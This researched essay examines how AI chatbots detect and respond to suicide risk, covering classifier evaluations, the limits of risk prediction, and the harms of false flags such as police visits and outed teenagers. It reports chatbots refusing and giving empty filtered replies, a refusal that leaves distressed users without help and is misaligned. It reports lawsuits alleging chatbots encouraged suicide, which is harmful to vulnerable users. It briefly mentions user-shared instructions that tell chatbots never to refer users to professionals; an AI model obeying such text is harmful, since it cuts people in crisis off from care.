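One reason is that people who are not suicidal make the same remarks. In an invented example, 0.15% of users are suicidal. Half of them state their intention outright in a given week, and one in 10,000 other users writes something that looks identical. About 88% of the people who write such a statement are suicidal. If 20% of suicidal users and 1% of everyone else write that they are a burden, only about 3% of the people who write this are suicidal. A classifier that ignores a single remark of this kind is usually right, but it misses the suicidal users who make one.

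Suicidal language is hard to separate from more general signs of depression or anxiety, even in real messages from people at high risk. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* used a small OpenAI model to find suicidal language in what teenagers had typed on their phones. The model did not separate the two well without labelled examples in its instructions, so the researchers gave it eight.

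Classifiers can also miss risk expressed in private language. One Ash user had explained a personal code in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and degrees of danger. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not react because the messages didn't mention suicide or self-harm. The chatbot interpreted the code correctly and offered crisis resources. A list of slang would not have helped the classifier, because the code was unique to this user.

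Test designers also tend to include too few indirect statements. Verily's set had about 80 ambiguous crisis messages out of 900, so a filter that missed only those would still have scored 91%. Verily's filter missed nine crisis messages, so it must have caught at least 71 of the ambiguous ones. But it only had to distinguish them from routine health questions. A harder test would include messages from people who are sad, tired or joking. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), which announces a broader test, says that most evaluations of AI in mental health have focused on emergencies.

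A narrower definition of a crisis usually misses more cases. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) had two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology help write rules for when a chatbot must offer crisis resources. After the team narrowed what counted as acute distress, among other changes, the specificity of its crisis signal on 94 labelled messages rose from 27.6% to 60.5%. Sensitivity fell from 94.4% to 83.3%, but the sample was so small that this meant catching 15 of 18 cases instead of 17.

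### Languages, dialects and groups

Most of this evidence comes from English text. Verily's messages were all in English. Nelson and colleagues suggest that language models often carry over well to other languages, but they did not test this. Lyu and colleagues say their rules are untested in other languages and countries.

Much of the research in other languages concerns different kinds of text. *Comparative analysis of BERT-based and generative large language models*, a 2024 study of Brazilian Portuguese, got promising results from GPT-4 and from BERTimbau, a model made for Portuguese. It urged caution with two other models and did not test any of them in patient monitoring. *Detection of suicidality from medical text using privacy-preserving large language models*, also from 2024, used psychiatric reports from an acute ward in a German city. Its model found mentions of suicidality well,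 but clinicians had written the reports, and a doctor's note that a patient has suicidal thoughts is much easier to classify than a patient's hint.

The accuracy of these classifiers for different dialects, ethnic groups and genders is mostly unknown. The main results for Ash, MindGuard and Verily's filter do not break errors down by any of these categories. Verily's messages contain many misspellings and texting abbreviations, but misspellings are not evidence of dialect, and the same features appear about as often in the harmless messages as in the others.

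A classifier can have high overall sensitivity and still miss many at-risk users in one group. Suppose 10% of users write in a dialect in which the classifier catches 60% of cases, and it catches 93% of cases among everyone else. Its overall sensitivity would be about 90%, and the company could publish that figure without disclosing the gap. The random sample from Ash had only six true cases, too few to reveal such a difference. Groups that joke darkly about death could also get far more false flags than others.

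The Ash sample also includes only users who agreed to share their data. If the people who refused tend to hint more and say less, the classifier would do worse with them than with the users in the audit.

Some evidence compares users by age, but it concerns chatbots' replies rather than detection. In a test of 25 models by the data company Scale AI, replies to users under 18 scored almost the same as replies to adults, at 70.7% and 71.0%. Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) warn in *DistressBench* that this evidence is weaker than it appears, because their under-18 conversations differ in how the young person talks, but the scoring criteria don't include the different kinds of help that a minor may need.

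### Recognising distress and responding to it

Tests of a chatbot's replies, including Anthropic's tests of Claude, cannot replace tests of detection. A chatbot can recognise that a user is suicidal and still reply poorly, and in the Ash audit the chatbot usually replied well when the classifier had flagged nothing.

DistressBench shows how much recognising a crisis can differ from responding well to it. It has 718 English conversations in which clinicians wrote the part of a person in distress over suicide or self-harm. For each conversation, a clinician also decided what a good reply should do, such as recognise the crisis, calm the situation or name a suitable service. Three AI models then judged whether each chatbot's final reply met these criteria. The median chatbot met 71.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the best met 88.4%. Meta, whose models took the top three places,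 bought a large stake in Scale AI in 2025.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Recognise the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give resources the user can act on | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |

Of the replies that met every criterion for recognising the crisis, 35.3% missed at least one criterion about resources. Some of those replies may still have included a referral, so the figure does not show that chatbots notice a crisis and then offer no referral in a third of cases. Nix (2026) uses similarly strong language in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, a TIME article about new research, and writes that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources".

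DistressBench does not support a claim that strong. Rein and colleagues reviewed 200 of the conversations in which a model had recognised the crisis but missed a resource criterion. In 94.5% of them, the chatbot had offered some route to human help, and in 77% it had named a crisis line or emergency service. If the remaining 5.5% is typical, chatbots offered no route to help in about 2% of the crises they recognised (5.5% of 35.3%). More often, the advice was incomplete or generic, or the chatbot mentioned help early on but left it out of the final reply.

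The recognition score doesn't measure a classifier's sensitivity either. Every conversation in the set involves distress, so the test can't measure how often a model detects a crisis where there is none. The score also depends on what the model's reply shows. Clinicians disagreed about whether a reply had to name the distress or could show understanding in other ways, and they agreed less on recognition than on any other dimension.

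A filter caused one model in the study to return an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations. It blocked 34.2% of conversations in which the user was becoming more agitated, but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. A test that counts refusals as safe would have given the model credit for every empty reply.

VERA-MH, a test developed at the mental-health company Spring Health, measures whether a chatbot notices possible suicide risk, asks about it, guides the person to human care, responds supportively and respects the limits of its role. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checked whether clinicians agreed with the test's automatic scoring. Six clinicians rated 90 conversations between chatbots and language models playing users, with three clinicians rating each conversation. All the authors have posts at Spring Health, as did the six clinicians.

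The clinicians' agreement had an alpha of 0.77, well above MindGuard's 0.57, though the tasks were different. When clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. An AI judge agreed with the clinicians' consensus at 0.81. But four AI judges caught only 77% to 85% of the replies that clinicians considered potentially very harmful, so a company that relied on such a judge alone would miss 15% to 23% of them.

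The simulated users were also poor at hiding suicidal thoughts. The researchers had told each language model how openly to discuss them, but clinicians' ratings of its openness matched the instruction only 36.5% of the time. This weakens VERA-MH as a test of the critical gap, since users who disclose little are the hardest to detect. Even so, one of the AI judges rated the chatbots as having failed in half of the conversations to establish whether the user was suicidal or unsafe.

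AI judges can contradict themselves. Lyu and colleagues used one to check whether replies contained the crisis resources they needed. Of the 65 replies that already included a US emergency or crisis number, it flagged 55 as missing a crisis resource. When asked separately whether the number was there, the same model found it in 54 of those 55. The team's alternative, a set of fixed rules, never made this mistake but gave more false alarms overall (48.1% against the judge's 28.4%). Each method missed 2 of the 13 replies that lacked a resource.

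The rules also recognise only American numbers. A reply that correctly gave a British user a British helpline would fail the check.

Better detection can still improve responses. In a separate experiment, Farinhas and colleagues had a language model play patients whose conversations began with ordinary stress and later turned into a crisis. One AI therapist failed to intervene in 25.1% of these conversations. When MindGuard monitored the messages and told the therapist about the risk, the failure rate fell to 7.6%. The tests used simulated patients and an AI judge, but they support using a classifier to prompt the chatbot as well as to display a banner.

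### What the labels measure

None of these datasets records what later happened to a suicidal person. Their labels record judgments of a text.

| Dataset | Who wrote the user's messages | What the labels record |
|---|---|---|
| Ash audit | Real users | Psychologists' opinion of whether a session contained suicidal ideation or self-injury |
| MindGuard | Psychologists playing patients | Other psychologists' opinion of whether a message showed imminent risk |
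| Verily | Language models | Two clinicians' opinion of whether a message described a crisis |
| VERA-MH | Language models | Clinicians' ratings of the chatbot's replies |
| DistressBench | Clinicians | AI judges' verdicts on whether a reply met a clinician's criteria |

In four of the five, the user was an actor or software, so no user was in danger. The labels are still useful, because a chatbot has to respond to what people write, and a psychologist's reading of a message is a reasonable guide to how it should respond. But real users in crisis may write quite differently, and only the Ash audit can show how.

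Disagreement over the correct labels also limits how accurate a classifier can appear. Clinicians who reviewed the NVIDIA messages for Nelson and colleagues changed the labels on 55 of the 794, or about 7%. The two raters in Lyu's study initially disagreed about whether crisis resources were needed for 14 of 94 messages. Researchers can't use labels this uncertain to distinguish a specificity of 99% from one of 99.9%.

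A larger problem is that tests of messages leave out people at risk who write nothing an expert would recognise as a warning sign. Suppose half of the people at risk in a given week are in this group. A classifier that catches 90% of the cases experts can recognise would then find only 45% of the people at risk.

Researchers could measure a classifier's accuracy better by asking a sample of consenting users, including many it had not flagged, directly about suicidal thoughts and comparing their answers with its results. Some people would still hide their thoughts, and the answers would describe only their state at the time. They would not show whether anyone can forecast a later attempt, which is a harder question.

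## Can a risk score predict suicide?

When the woman with the cover letter tells a chatbot that she wishes she were dead, a classifier only has to recognise what she said. Predicting whether she will attempt suicide in the next month is a different task, because the answer depends on events that haven't happened yet, such as whether she gets the job.

A classifier could detect suicidal thoughts perfectly and still be bad at predicting suicide attempts, because most people who think about suicide don't attempt it. In SAMHSA's 2025 survey, 5.3% of American adults had serious thoughts of suicide during the year and 0.9% made an attempt. If a classifier flagged exactly the people who had such thoughts, and every attempt came from that group, only 17% of the people flagged would have attempted suicide that year. Deaths are much rarer. At a rate of one per 10,000 people a year, about one flagged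 person in 530 would die by suicide.

Chatbot tests like the one by Bentley and colleagues can't measure how well a risk score predicts suicide attempts, because a simulated user with an assigned risk level has no later behavior to check the score against.

### What 53 studies found

Researchers have tried to predict suicide for about 50 years, first with questionnaires and more recently with machine learning. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 machine-learning studies, which covered 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or self-harm. Most of the data came from health records, insurance claims and national registries.

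Spittal and colleagues included only studies that predicted suicide or self-harm that led to hospital treatment, used at least two facts about each person, and reported enough data to count the right and wrong predictions. They left out studies that predicted only suicidal thoughts or relied on people's own reports of attempts. Where a study gave results for several thresholds, they used the threshold that flagged the top 5% of scores.

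The table separates cohort studies from case-control studies. A cohort study takes a group of people and checks who later had the outcome. A case-control study starts with people who had the outcome and picks people who didn't for comparison. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

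| Outcome and design | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 17% |
| Suicide or self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 9% |
| Self-harm, case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 16% |

In the cohort studies, the algorithms missed more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide. At least 83% of the people they flagged did neither. Even these predictive values depend on base rates that were fairly high because many of the studies followed psychiatric patients. The 6% predictive value for suicide was based on a suicide rate of 0.7% a year, about 70 times that of the general population.

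The studies were mostly weak. Spittal and colleagues judged only three to be at low risk of bias, with 26 at high risk and 24 unclear. They excluded another 48 studies that reported too little data, and they had no suitable way to check whether researchers had left disappointing results unpublished.

The review concluded that the algorithms were no better than the old questionnaires, and not accurate enough for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. The algorithms met one of 12 principles for a sound screening programme and partly met another. In one study the review discusses, people with the top 5% of risk scores accounted for 48% of suicides over the next 90 days. That is nearly ten times the share expected by chance, but a service that treated only this group would miss the other 52%.

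### From a likelihood ratio to a predictive value

The most useful part of the review for a chatbot company is a calculation that shows how the same algorithm would perform in different populations. It uses the positive likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often an algorithm flags people who go on to have the outcome than people who don't:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1 - \text{specificity}}$$

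Suppose 10,000 people leave hospital after treatment for self-harm, and 200 of them (2%) die by suicide within a year. The odds of suicide are 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. An algorithm with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95% flags 100 of the 200 who die by suicide and 490 of the other 9,800. Among the flagged people, the odds are 100 to 490, or 1 to 4.9. These odds are ten times higher because the algorithm flags 50% of the people who die by suicide and 5% of those who don't. The ratio of these two rates, 10, is called the likelihood ratio.

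The same steps work for any base rate *p*:

$$\text{prior odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\text{new odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\text{new odds}}{1 + \text{new odds}}$$

With a likelihood ratio of 10, slightly better than the pooled results in the review, the calculation goes as follows.

| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Prior odds | New odds | Positive predictive value |
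|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.0001 ÷ 0.9999 = 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.001 ÷ 1.001 = 0.1% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 0.02 ÷ 0.98 = 0.0204 | 0.204 | 0.204 ÷ 1.204 = 17% |
| Repeat self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 0.16 ÷ 0.84 = 0.1905 | 1.905 | 1.905 ÷ 2.905 = 66% |

An algorithm that is right for 66% of the patients it flags in the last row would be right for only one in 1,000 of the people it flags in the general public, shown in the first row. The 66% figure also refers to self-harm over a year, not death. Clinicians usually want to know about the next few days or weeks, when the base rate is lower. After discharge from a psychiatric hospital, the rate of self-harm is 6.5% over a year but 2.1% over four weeks. Even with a likelihood ratio of 20, the predictive value over those four weeks is only 30%.

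A chatbot company would probably care about an even shorter period. If 0.9% of adults attempt suicide in a year, and the attempts are spread evenly, about 0.017% do so in a given week. A likelihood ratio of 10 raises that to 0.17%, or about one flagged user in 580. The ratio would have to be nearly 5,800 for half of the flagged users to make an attempt that week.

Ratios far above 10 usually come with lower sensitivity. One American study in the review, of general hospital patients, had a ratio of 62, but its algorithm identified only 7% of the patients who later harmed themselves.

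### Why case-control studies flatter a predictor

In a case-control study, the researchers choose what share of the sample has the outcome. One study in the review used data on 600 children from emergency departments, 47% of whom were self-harm cases. Its algorithm had a positive predictive value of 90% and a likelihood ratio of 10.4. At the 2.1% base rate that Spittal and colleagues used for self-harm, the same likelihood ratio gives a positive predictive value of 18%.

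A case-control design can also make the task too easy. A Turkish study compared people who had come to an emergency department after a suicide attempt with healthy controls. A clinician has the much harder job of distinguishing between two distressed patients, only one of whom will make an attempt. The easier comparison may explain why the area under the curve for self-harm was 0.93 in case-control studies and 0.80 in cohort studies. Sensitivity differed even more, at 82% against 46%, though some of that gap may come from lower thresholds in the case-control studies.

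Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, explain that a model trained on an artificial mix of cases and controls will also overestimate risk unless its developers correct for the sampling. Rebalancing the data to give rare cases more weight has the same effect. Developers did this for 41 of the 167 models in the paper's review, and recalibrated only one afterwards. Some developers also used information recorded right up to the suicidal event, which nobody would have had in time to prevent it.

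A chatbot company could easily make the same mistakes. A classifier trained on the last conversations of 500 users who died by suicide and 500 ordinary conversations might separate the two groups very well. But it would have learned to recognise a crisis in hindsight, and its scores would greatly exaggerate an average user's risk.

### Should a score decide who gets care?

In *Self-harm* (2024), the current text of a 2022 guideline, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) tells clinicians not to use risk scales to predict suicide or repeat self-harm, or to decide whom to treat or discharge. NICE also tells them not to sort patients into low, medium and high risk for these purposes.

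*Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) gives the committee's reasons. The committee thought the scales predicted poorly and that services used them to withhold care from people with low scores. It also worried that a fixed label would make risk look static, so staff would overlook new dangers.

NICE wants mental-health professionals to assess the needs of everyone who has self-harmed. They should ask about the person's history, problems that could change, upcoming events and sources of support, then combine these into an explanation that guides a care plan. A similar account of the woman with the cover letter would include her depression, her isolation, the job she is waiting to hear about and a brother who calls. Unlike a score of 62 out of 100, that account would suggest several ways to help her.

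NICE had little evidence for its position. Its committee found no studies that compared care with and without risk assessment, so it relied mainly on its own experience, along with two British studies of whether different kinds of staff judged risk differently. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, object that NICE ignored a large body of research on how well the models predict. They also criticise NHS England for extending the advice in 2025 to all mental-health practitioners without a new evidence review.

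American organisations put more emphasis on screening. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, recommends that behavioural health services screen every patient over 12 for suicidal ideation, according to Spittal and colleagues. The US Preventive Services Task Force, however, does not recommend screening for suicide risk in primary care. A 2024 guideline from the Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense treats screening as an important part of routine care but leaves open whether prediction models reduce suicide.

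The Joint Commission's and NICE's positions are largely compatible. Asking patients whether they are having suicidal thoughts is a way to detect a current state, while NICE objects to using a score to predict suicide or ration care. A clinic can ask everyone the question and then assess each person's needs. The two approaches conflict only if the clinic uses the answers to decide who gets no help.

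### The case for prediction

Defenders of prediction point out that clinicians already estimate risk when they decide whom to admit or call back. Without a model, clinicians usually rely on unaided judgement, which can also lead them to refuse people care. Seyedsalehi and Fazel argue that nobody has shown whether models make this problem better or worse. Their point is fair, though Fazel helped develop some of the prediction tools they discuss.

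The models may also rank patients better than critics suggest. In tests on new groups of patients, Seyedsalehi and colleagues found a median area under the curve of 0.81, similar to models in heart and lung medicine. They identified five models that performed well. But researchers had tested only 14 of the 167 models on new patients, and every study that developed a model was at high risk of bias. Two of the five, both for predicting suicide deaths, overestimated the risk two- to four-fold among the highest-scoring 0.5% of patients, the group for whom a service is most likely to act.

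A risk score can rank people well and still have a low predictive value, which can be good enough if the response is cheap. Spittal and colleagues describe a simulation in which follow-up contact was cost-effective when the test had a sensitivity of at least 17% and a specificity of 95%. For cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment, the required sensitivity was 36%. The pooled sensitivity for suicide in cohort studies was 45% at the same specificity, which is above both thresholds.

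Spittal and colleagues reply that such a high threshold would leave out most of the people who go on to harm themselves, many of whom could have benefited. They would rather offer effective aftercare to everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm. This argument is strong for a hospital, where the group is small and already at high risk, but weaker for a chatbot with a billion users, because no company could arrange follow-up calls for all of them. A company can still make the chatbot kinder and more careful with everyone without predicting anyone's risk, so a risk score would have to improve on that.

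Trials are needed to show whether acting on a score prevents suicides. Seyedsalehi and Fazel report that one is under way in three American health systems, comparing suicide attempts among patients whose clinicians use a prediction model with attempts among patients receiving usual care.

Studies of teenagers report better results, but they are poor evidence that anyone can forecast a teenager's next suicide attempt. *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported a pooled sensitivity of 80% for suicide attempts. Of its 42 studies, nine were cross-sectional, meaning they measured the risk factors and the outcome at the same time, and four were case-control studies. Only five tested a model on outside data.

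### Could conversations predict better than health records?

The best reason to think that a chatbot company could predict suicide better than a hospital is that someone's messages can change within an hour, while their health record may not change for months between appointments.

Adding text to models based on health records has so far improved suicide prediction only slightly. *Post-discharge suicide prediction among US veterans* describes a case-control study that used software to extract patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. Adding this information raised one model's area under the curve for suicide within 180 days of discharge from 0.836 to 0.843. But clinicians wrote the notes, so the result is weak evidence of what patients' own words might add.

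*In their own words* (Treves, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) examined what five American adolescents typed on their phones in the 30 days before a hospital stay for a suicidal crisis. In four of the five, suicide-related language and negative messages became more common in the last ten days. One teenager's suicide-related language was 11 times its usual level on the day before admission. Typed text was available on 96% of days, while the adolescents had answered survey questions on only about a third.

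However, the same signals appeared at times when no crisis followed. Treves and colleagues chose these five from a study of 223 high-risk adolescents because they had been hospitalised, and did not examine how often the others' language changed in the same way, so a predictive value can't be calculated from their study. They also could not distinguish a joke from a plan using their word list.

Jokes are a serious problem for this approach. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* found that only 14.5% of suicide-related entries expressed the writer's own current, active and sincere suicidal thoughts or behaviour, while about 20% were jokes or exaggeration. Adolescents with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour used suicide-related language only modestly more often, and the study did not test whether such language predicted later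 attempts. The study has authors at the company that makes the app used to collect the text.

Crisis helplines have large collections of chats, but research on them has also focused on people's state during the chat. *Changes in Mental State for Help-Seekers of Lifeline Australia's Online Chat Service* found that negative language declined over the course of a conversation. The decline is encouraging, but it doesn't show what happened to people afterward.

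No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have matched conversations with a general chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude, to users' later suicide attempts or deaths, so claims that such conversations can predict suicide are untested.

Testing them would require users' consent and a way to learn what later happened to those users. By a common rule of thumb, a study that checks a prediction model should include at least 100 people with the outcome. At the base rates above, that means following about a million users for a year to study deaths, but only about 11,000 to study attempts. A large chatbot company could readily run the study of attempts, though it would have to rely partly on users' own reports, because many attempts never lead to hospital treatment.

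The researchers would also have to record how the chatbot responded to each user. If the chatbot persuades a user with a high score to call a friend and the user doesn't attempt suicide, the score will look like a false alarm even though it may have helped save their life.

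## What harm follows from flagging too many users or too few?

Risk scores predict suicide attempts so poorly that any chatbot company acting on them will flag some users who are in no danger and miss some who are in danger. How much harm these errors cause depends on how the company responds to a flag.

A hypothetical 41-year-old novelist has taken medication for bipolar disorder for years and has been well for most of that time. Her new book includes a man's suicide, and she asks a chatbot for help with the chapter where his daughter finds out. A classifier wrongly flags her as suicidal.

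### Banners, refusals and helplines

If the company only shows a banner with a helpline number, the novelist loses a few seconds closing it and returns to her chapter. If the banner appears every evening, she might also learn to ignore it and overlook it later, when she needs it. This is a plausible guess rather than a research finding.

A refusal harms her more, because if the chatbot won't discuss the chapter and displays only a phone number, she loses the help she came for. The same reply may be much worse for a user who is in distress and feels abandoned. Saltz and Leibowicz support this concern with research on "warm handoffs", in which one provider personally connects a patient to the next. For adolescents with depression and anxiety, warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals. The comparison suggests that how a referral is made matters, but it doesn't measure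 what happens to people when a chatbot stops talking to them.

The phone number is still worth giving, because crisis lines seem to help many callers. In *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes* (2007), Gould, Kalafat and colleagues studied 1,085 suicidal callers to eight American centres and found that they became significantly less suicidal during the call. They interviewed 380 of the callers again within a few weeks, and about 12% said, without prompting, that the call had kept them from harming or killing themselves. The study had no control group, and people who agreed to a second interview may have been doing better than the rest.

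A chatbot can give a user a helpline number and stay in the conversation. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist interviewed in *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (Frances, 2025), wants chatbots to connect people in an acute crisis to a helpline and suggest ways to lower their stress during the call. She also wants chatbot companies to help pay for crisis services, so that trained people are available to take over.

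### Teen rules, face scans and human review

If the company instead mistakes the novelist for a teenager, ChatGPT's teen restrictions could block her chapter until she proves her age with a selfie or a government ID.

PiunikaWeb collected complaints from adults in this position in late 2025. One subscriber asked why paying by credit card didn't prove they were an adult, and others threatened to move to a competitor. Another replied to the verification email that their Google account was more than 18 years old, and OpenAI changed their age manually without asking for ID. These examples come from posts on Reddit and X, so they show what people objected to but not how many adults were affected, and they leave out anyone who gave up without complaining. An adult who has no current ID or is afraid of a face scan would have more to lose than a subscriber who is only annoyed.

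OpenAI also faces pressure to flag more users. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued the company, partly because they said it hadn't taken appropriate steps to find out whether users were children (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Stricter checks would address this complaint, but they would also send more adults through the appeal process.

Human review can catch mistaken flags, but it also intrudes on users' privacy. A reviewer who opened the novelist's conversation would probably see within a minute that it was fiction and stop a mistaken alert to her relatives. But a stranger would have read her unfinished chapter and whatever else she had told the chatbot that evening. Someone who had mentioned an affair or an uncertain immigration status might find this alarming even if the reviewer did nothing. This harm is hard to measure, partly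 because users may never learn that anyone read their messages.

### When an alert reaches the wrong person

Adults choose their own Trusted Contact, which limits the damage from a mistaken alert. Teenagers have much less choice about who is alerted. A gay 15-year-old who has not come out to his parents might write a bleak short story about a boy like himself. Even if the alert to his parents says only that self-harm came up, they may demand to know why, or search his phone.

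Software that schools use to monitor pupils online offers some evidence about this danger. In *Hidden Harms*, a 2022 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, 29% of LGBTQ+ students said that monitoring had outed them or someone they knew. That figure includes students who only knew someone who was outed, so dozens of answers could refer to the same incident. School software may also reveal searches and messages that a general alert would leave out.

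An alert can endanger a user even when the classifier is right. Amara, the testers' character with an abusive father, was suicidal, so an alert to her father would have counted as a correct detection, and a company that measures only false positives would have recorded it as a success.

### Police, welfare checks and involuntary admission

The most serious response to a flag is to send the police or an ambulance. OpenAI said in 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, but recent lawsuits over violence could make companies less cautious about involving the police. In April 2026 the families of seven people injured or killed in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued OpenAI and Altman for failing to notify the police about the alleged shooter. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that people present at the shooting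 filed another 30 complaints on September 2. In a case over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

These cases concern threats to other people, which OpenAI already treats differently from self-harm. But a company that loses such a case may decide that calling the police is safer whenever it is unsure.

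For the novelist, that could mean police officers at her door late at night because of a chapter. The visit would frighten and embarrass her, and for some people it would be dangerous. Experts and people with experience of suicidal crises told Saltz and Leibowicz that "active rescue", in which emergency services intervene whether or not the person agrees, is often fraught, especially for minority groups at higher risk of police violence. Their primer gives no figure for how often welfare checks end in injury.

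The evidence on involuntary admission is stronger. In *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy studied people brought in for psychiatric evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Some doctors there commit patients more readily than others, and which doctor a patient sees is largely a matter of chance. The researchers could therefore make a fair comparison among borderline patients, whom some doctors would have admitted and others would have sent home. Admission roughly doubled these patients' risk of death by suicide or overdose over the next three months.

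The result doesn't apply to people whom every doctor would admit, and admission may well save some of their lives. The novelist is at the other extreme, because almost any doctor would send her home. The study is most relevant to somewhat unwell users whom a nervous company reports just in case.

Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that even among people correctly judged to be at high risk, only three or four in a hundred die by suicide over the next couple of years. If police were sent to all hundred, few of the visits would require officers, though many of the people would need help.

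### Do people say less when someone may be watching?

Wrong flags can also affect users who are never flagged, because those who hear about police visits or alerts may stop telling chatbots the truth. Whiteside told Frances that many people are afraid to admit to suicidal thoughts because they expect to be judged, treated differently or denied control over their choices. Saltz and Leibowicz heard that some people avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary psychiatric hold.

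Research on therapy patients supports these accounts. Blanchard and Farber asked 66 people why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists (*It Is Never Okay to Talk about Suicide*, 2020). Seventy percent cited unwanted practical consequences, above all involuntary hospitalisation, which many expected even for mild thoughts. Shame mattered less. Nearly half said they would be more honest if the threat of hospitalisation were reduced or controlled. The sample was small, and because it included only people who had hidden such thoughts, the study cannot show how common hiding them is.

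In an earlier survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, 58% of students at monitored schools agreed that they didn't share their true thoughts online because someone might be watching. The question wasn't specifically about suicide. Neither study involved chatbots, whose users may behave differently because many don't know that a classifier scans their messages.

A simple calculation shows why a modest drop in disclosure would matter. The number of people whom a detection system helps is roughly

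$$\text{people helped} = N \times d \times s \times h$$

where *N* is the number of users at risk, *d* is the share who tell the chatbot, *s* is the classifier's sensitivity among those who tell it, and *h* is the share of detected users whom the response helps.

Suppose 1,000 users are at risk, 60% tell the chatbot they are, and the classifier catches 90% of those, or 540 people. If a mild response, such as a kind reply with a helpline number, helps 20% of them, it helps 108. If the company instead announces that it will call the police, and disclosure falls to 40%, the classifier catches 360 people. The police would then have to help 30% of them to match the mild response. The 200 people who no longer tell the chatbot would also lose whatever comfort the conversation would have given them.

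The classifier's measured sensitivity would be 90% in both cases, so the company could not tell from its test results that its system was finding far fewer people in danger.

Some people might disclose more if they knew that it would bring help. An adult who has named a Trusted Contact has agreed to the consequence in advance, which removes part of the fear of losing control. A company could measure either effect by telling randomly chosen groups of users about different responses and comparing what they then disclose. It would need to follow up outside the chat, because users might stop disclosing either because they felt better or because they had become more guarded.

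### Sophie Rottenberg

The harm from flagging too few users is harder to track case by case, because a company usually learns that it missed someone only after something terrible has happened. In one documented case, 29-year-old Sophie Rottenberg confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT and hid them from everyone else.

Chatterjee describes a driven woman who had left her job as a health policy analyst and spent the summer of 2024 travelling. That autumn, while looking for work, she complained of anxiety and poor sleep, which her parents put down to the job search. By Thanksgiving she was using the word "depression". She died by suicide in early February 2025. Months later, her best friend asked to see her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, which she had used as a therapist named Harry.

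Age rules would not have covered Rottenberg, and the danger was visible only in her messages. ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line, so it had detected at least some of the risk, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted the service. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told Chatterjee that people who intend to die need a connection to someone trained to assess them and get them into care, which she said AI tools do not provide.

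Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. That may be right, because someone who can confide in a chatbot at any hour has less need to tell a friend. But Rottenberg might also have told nobody at all, and the transcript can't show what she would have done without ChatGPT.

In response to Chatterjee, OpenAI said that it trains ChatGPT to recognise warning signs and refer people to help. Its Trusted Contact scheme arrived 15 months after Rottenberg's death, and she might not have used it, because she would have had to name one of the people from whom she was hiding her distress. Users can also try to switch referrals off. Whiteside says that suicidal people share instructions online that tell a chatbot to act as their therapist and never refer them to a professional.

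Reiley and her husband chose not to sue. She is a journalist, and she has told her daughter's story publicly to press the industry to change.

### What families allege and how companies answer

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that a chatbot modelled on a television character had encouraged him to take his own life, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Sewell had also had sexualised conversations with the chatbot.

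*Raine v. OpenAI* followed in August 2025. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, allege that ChatGPT coached him to kill himself. Their claims include wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. Strict liability requires a claimant to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

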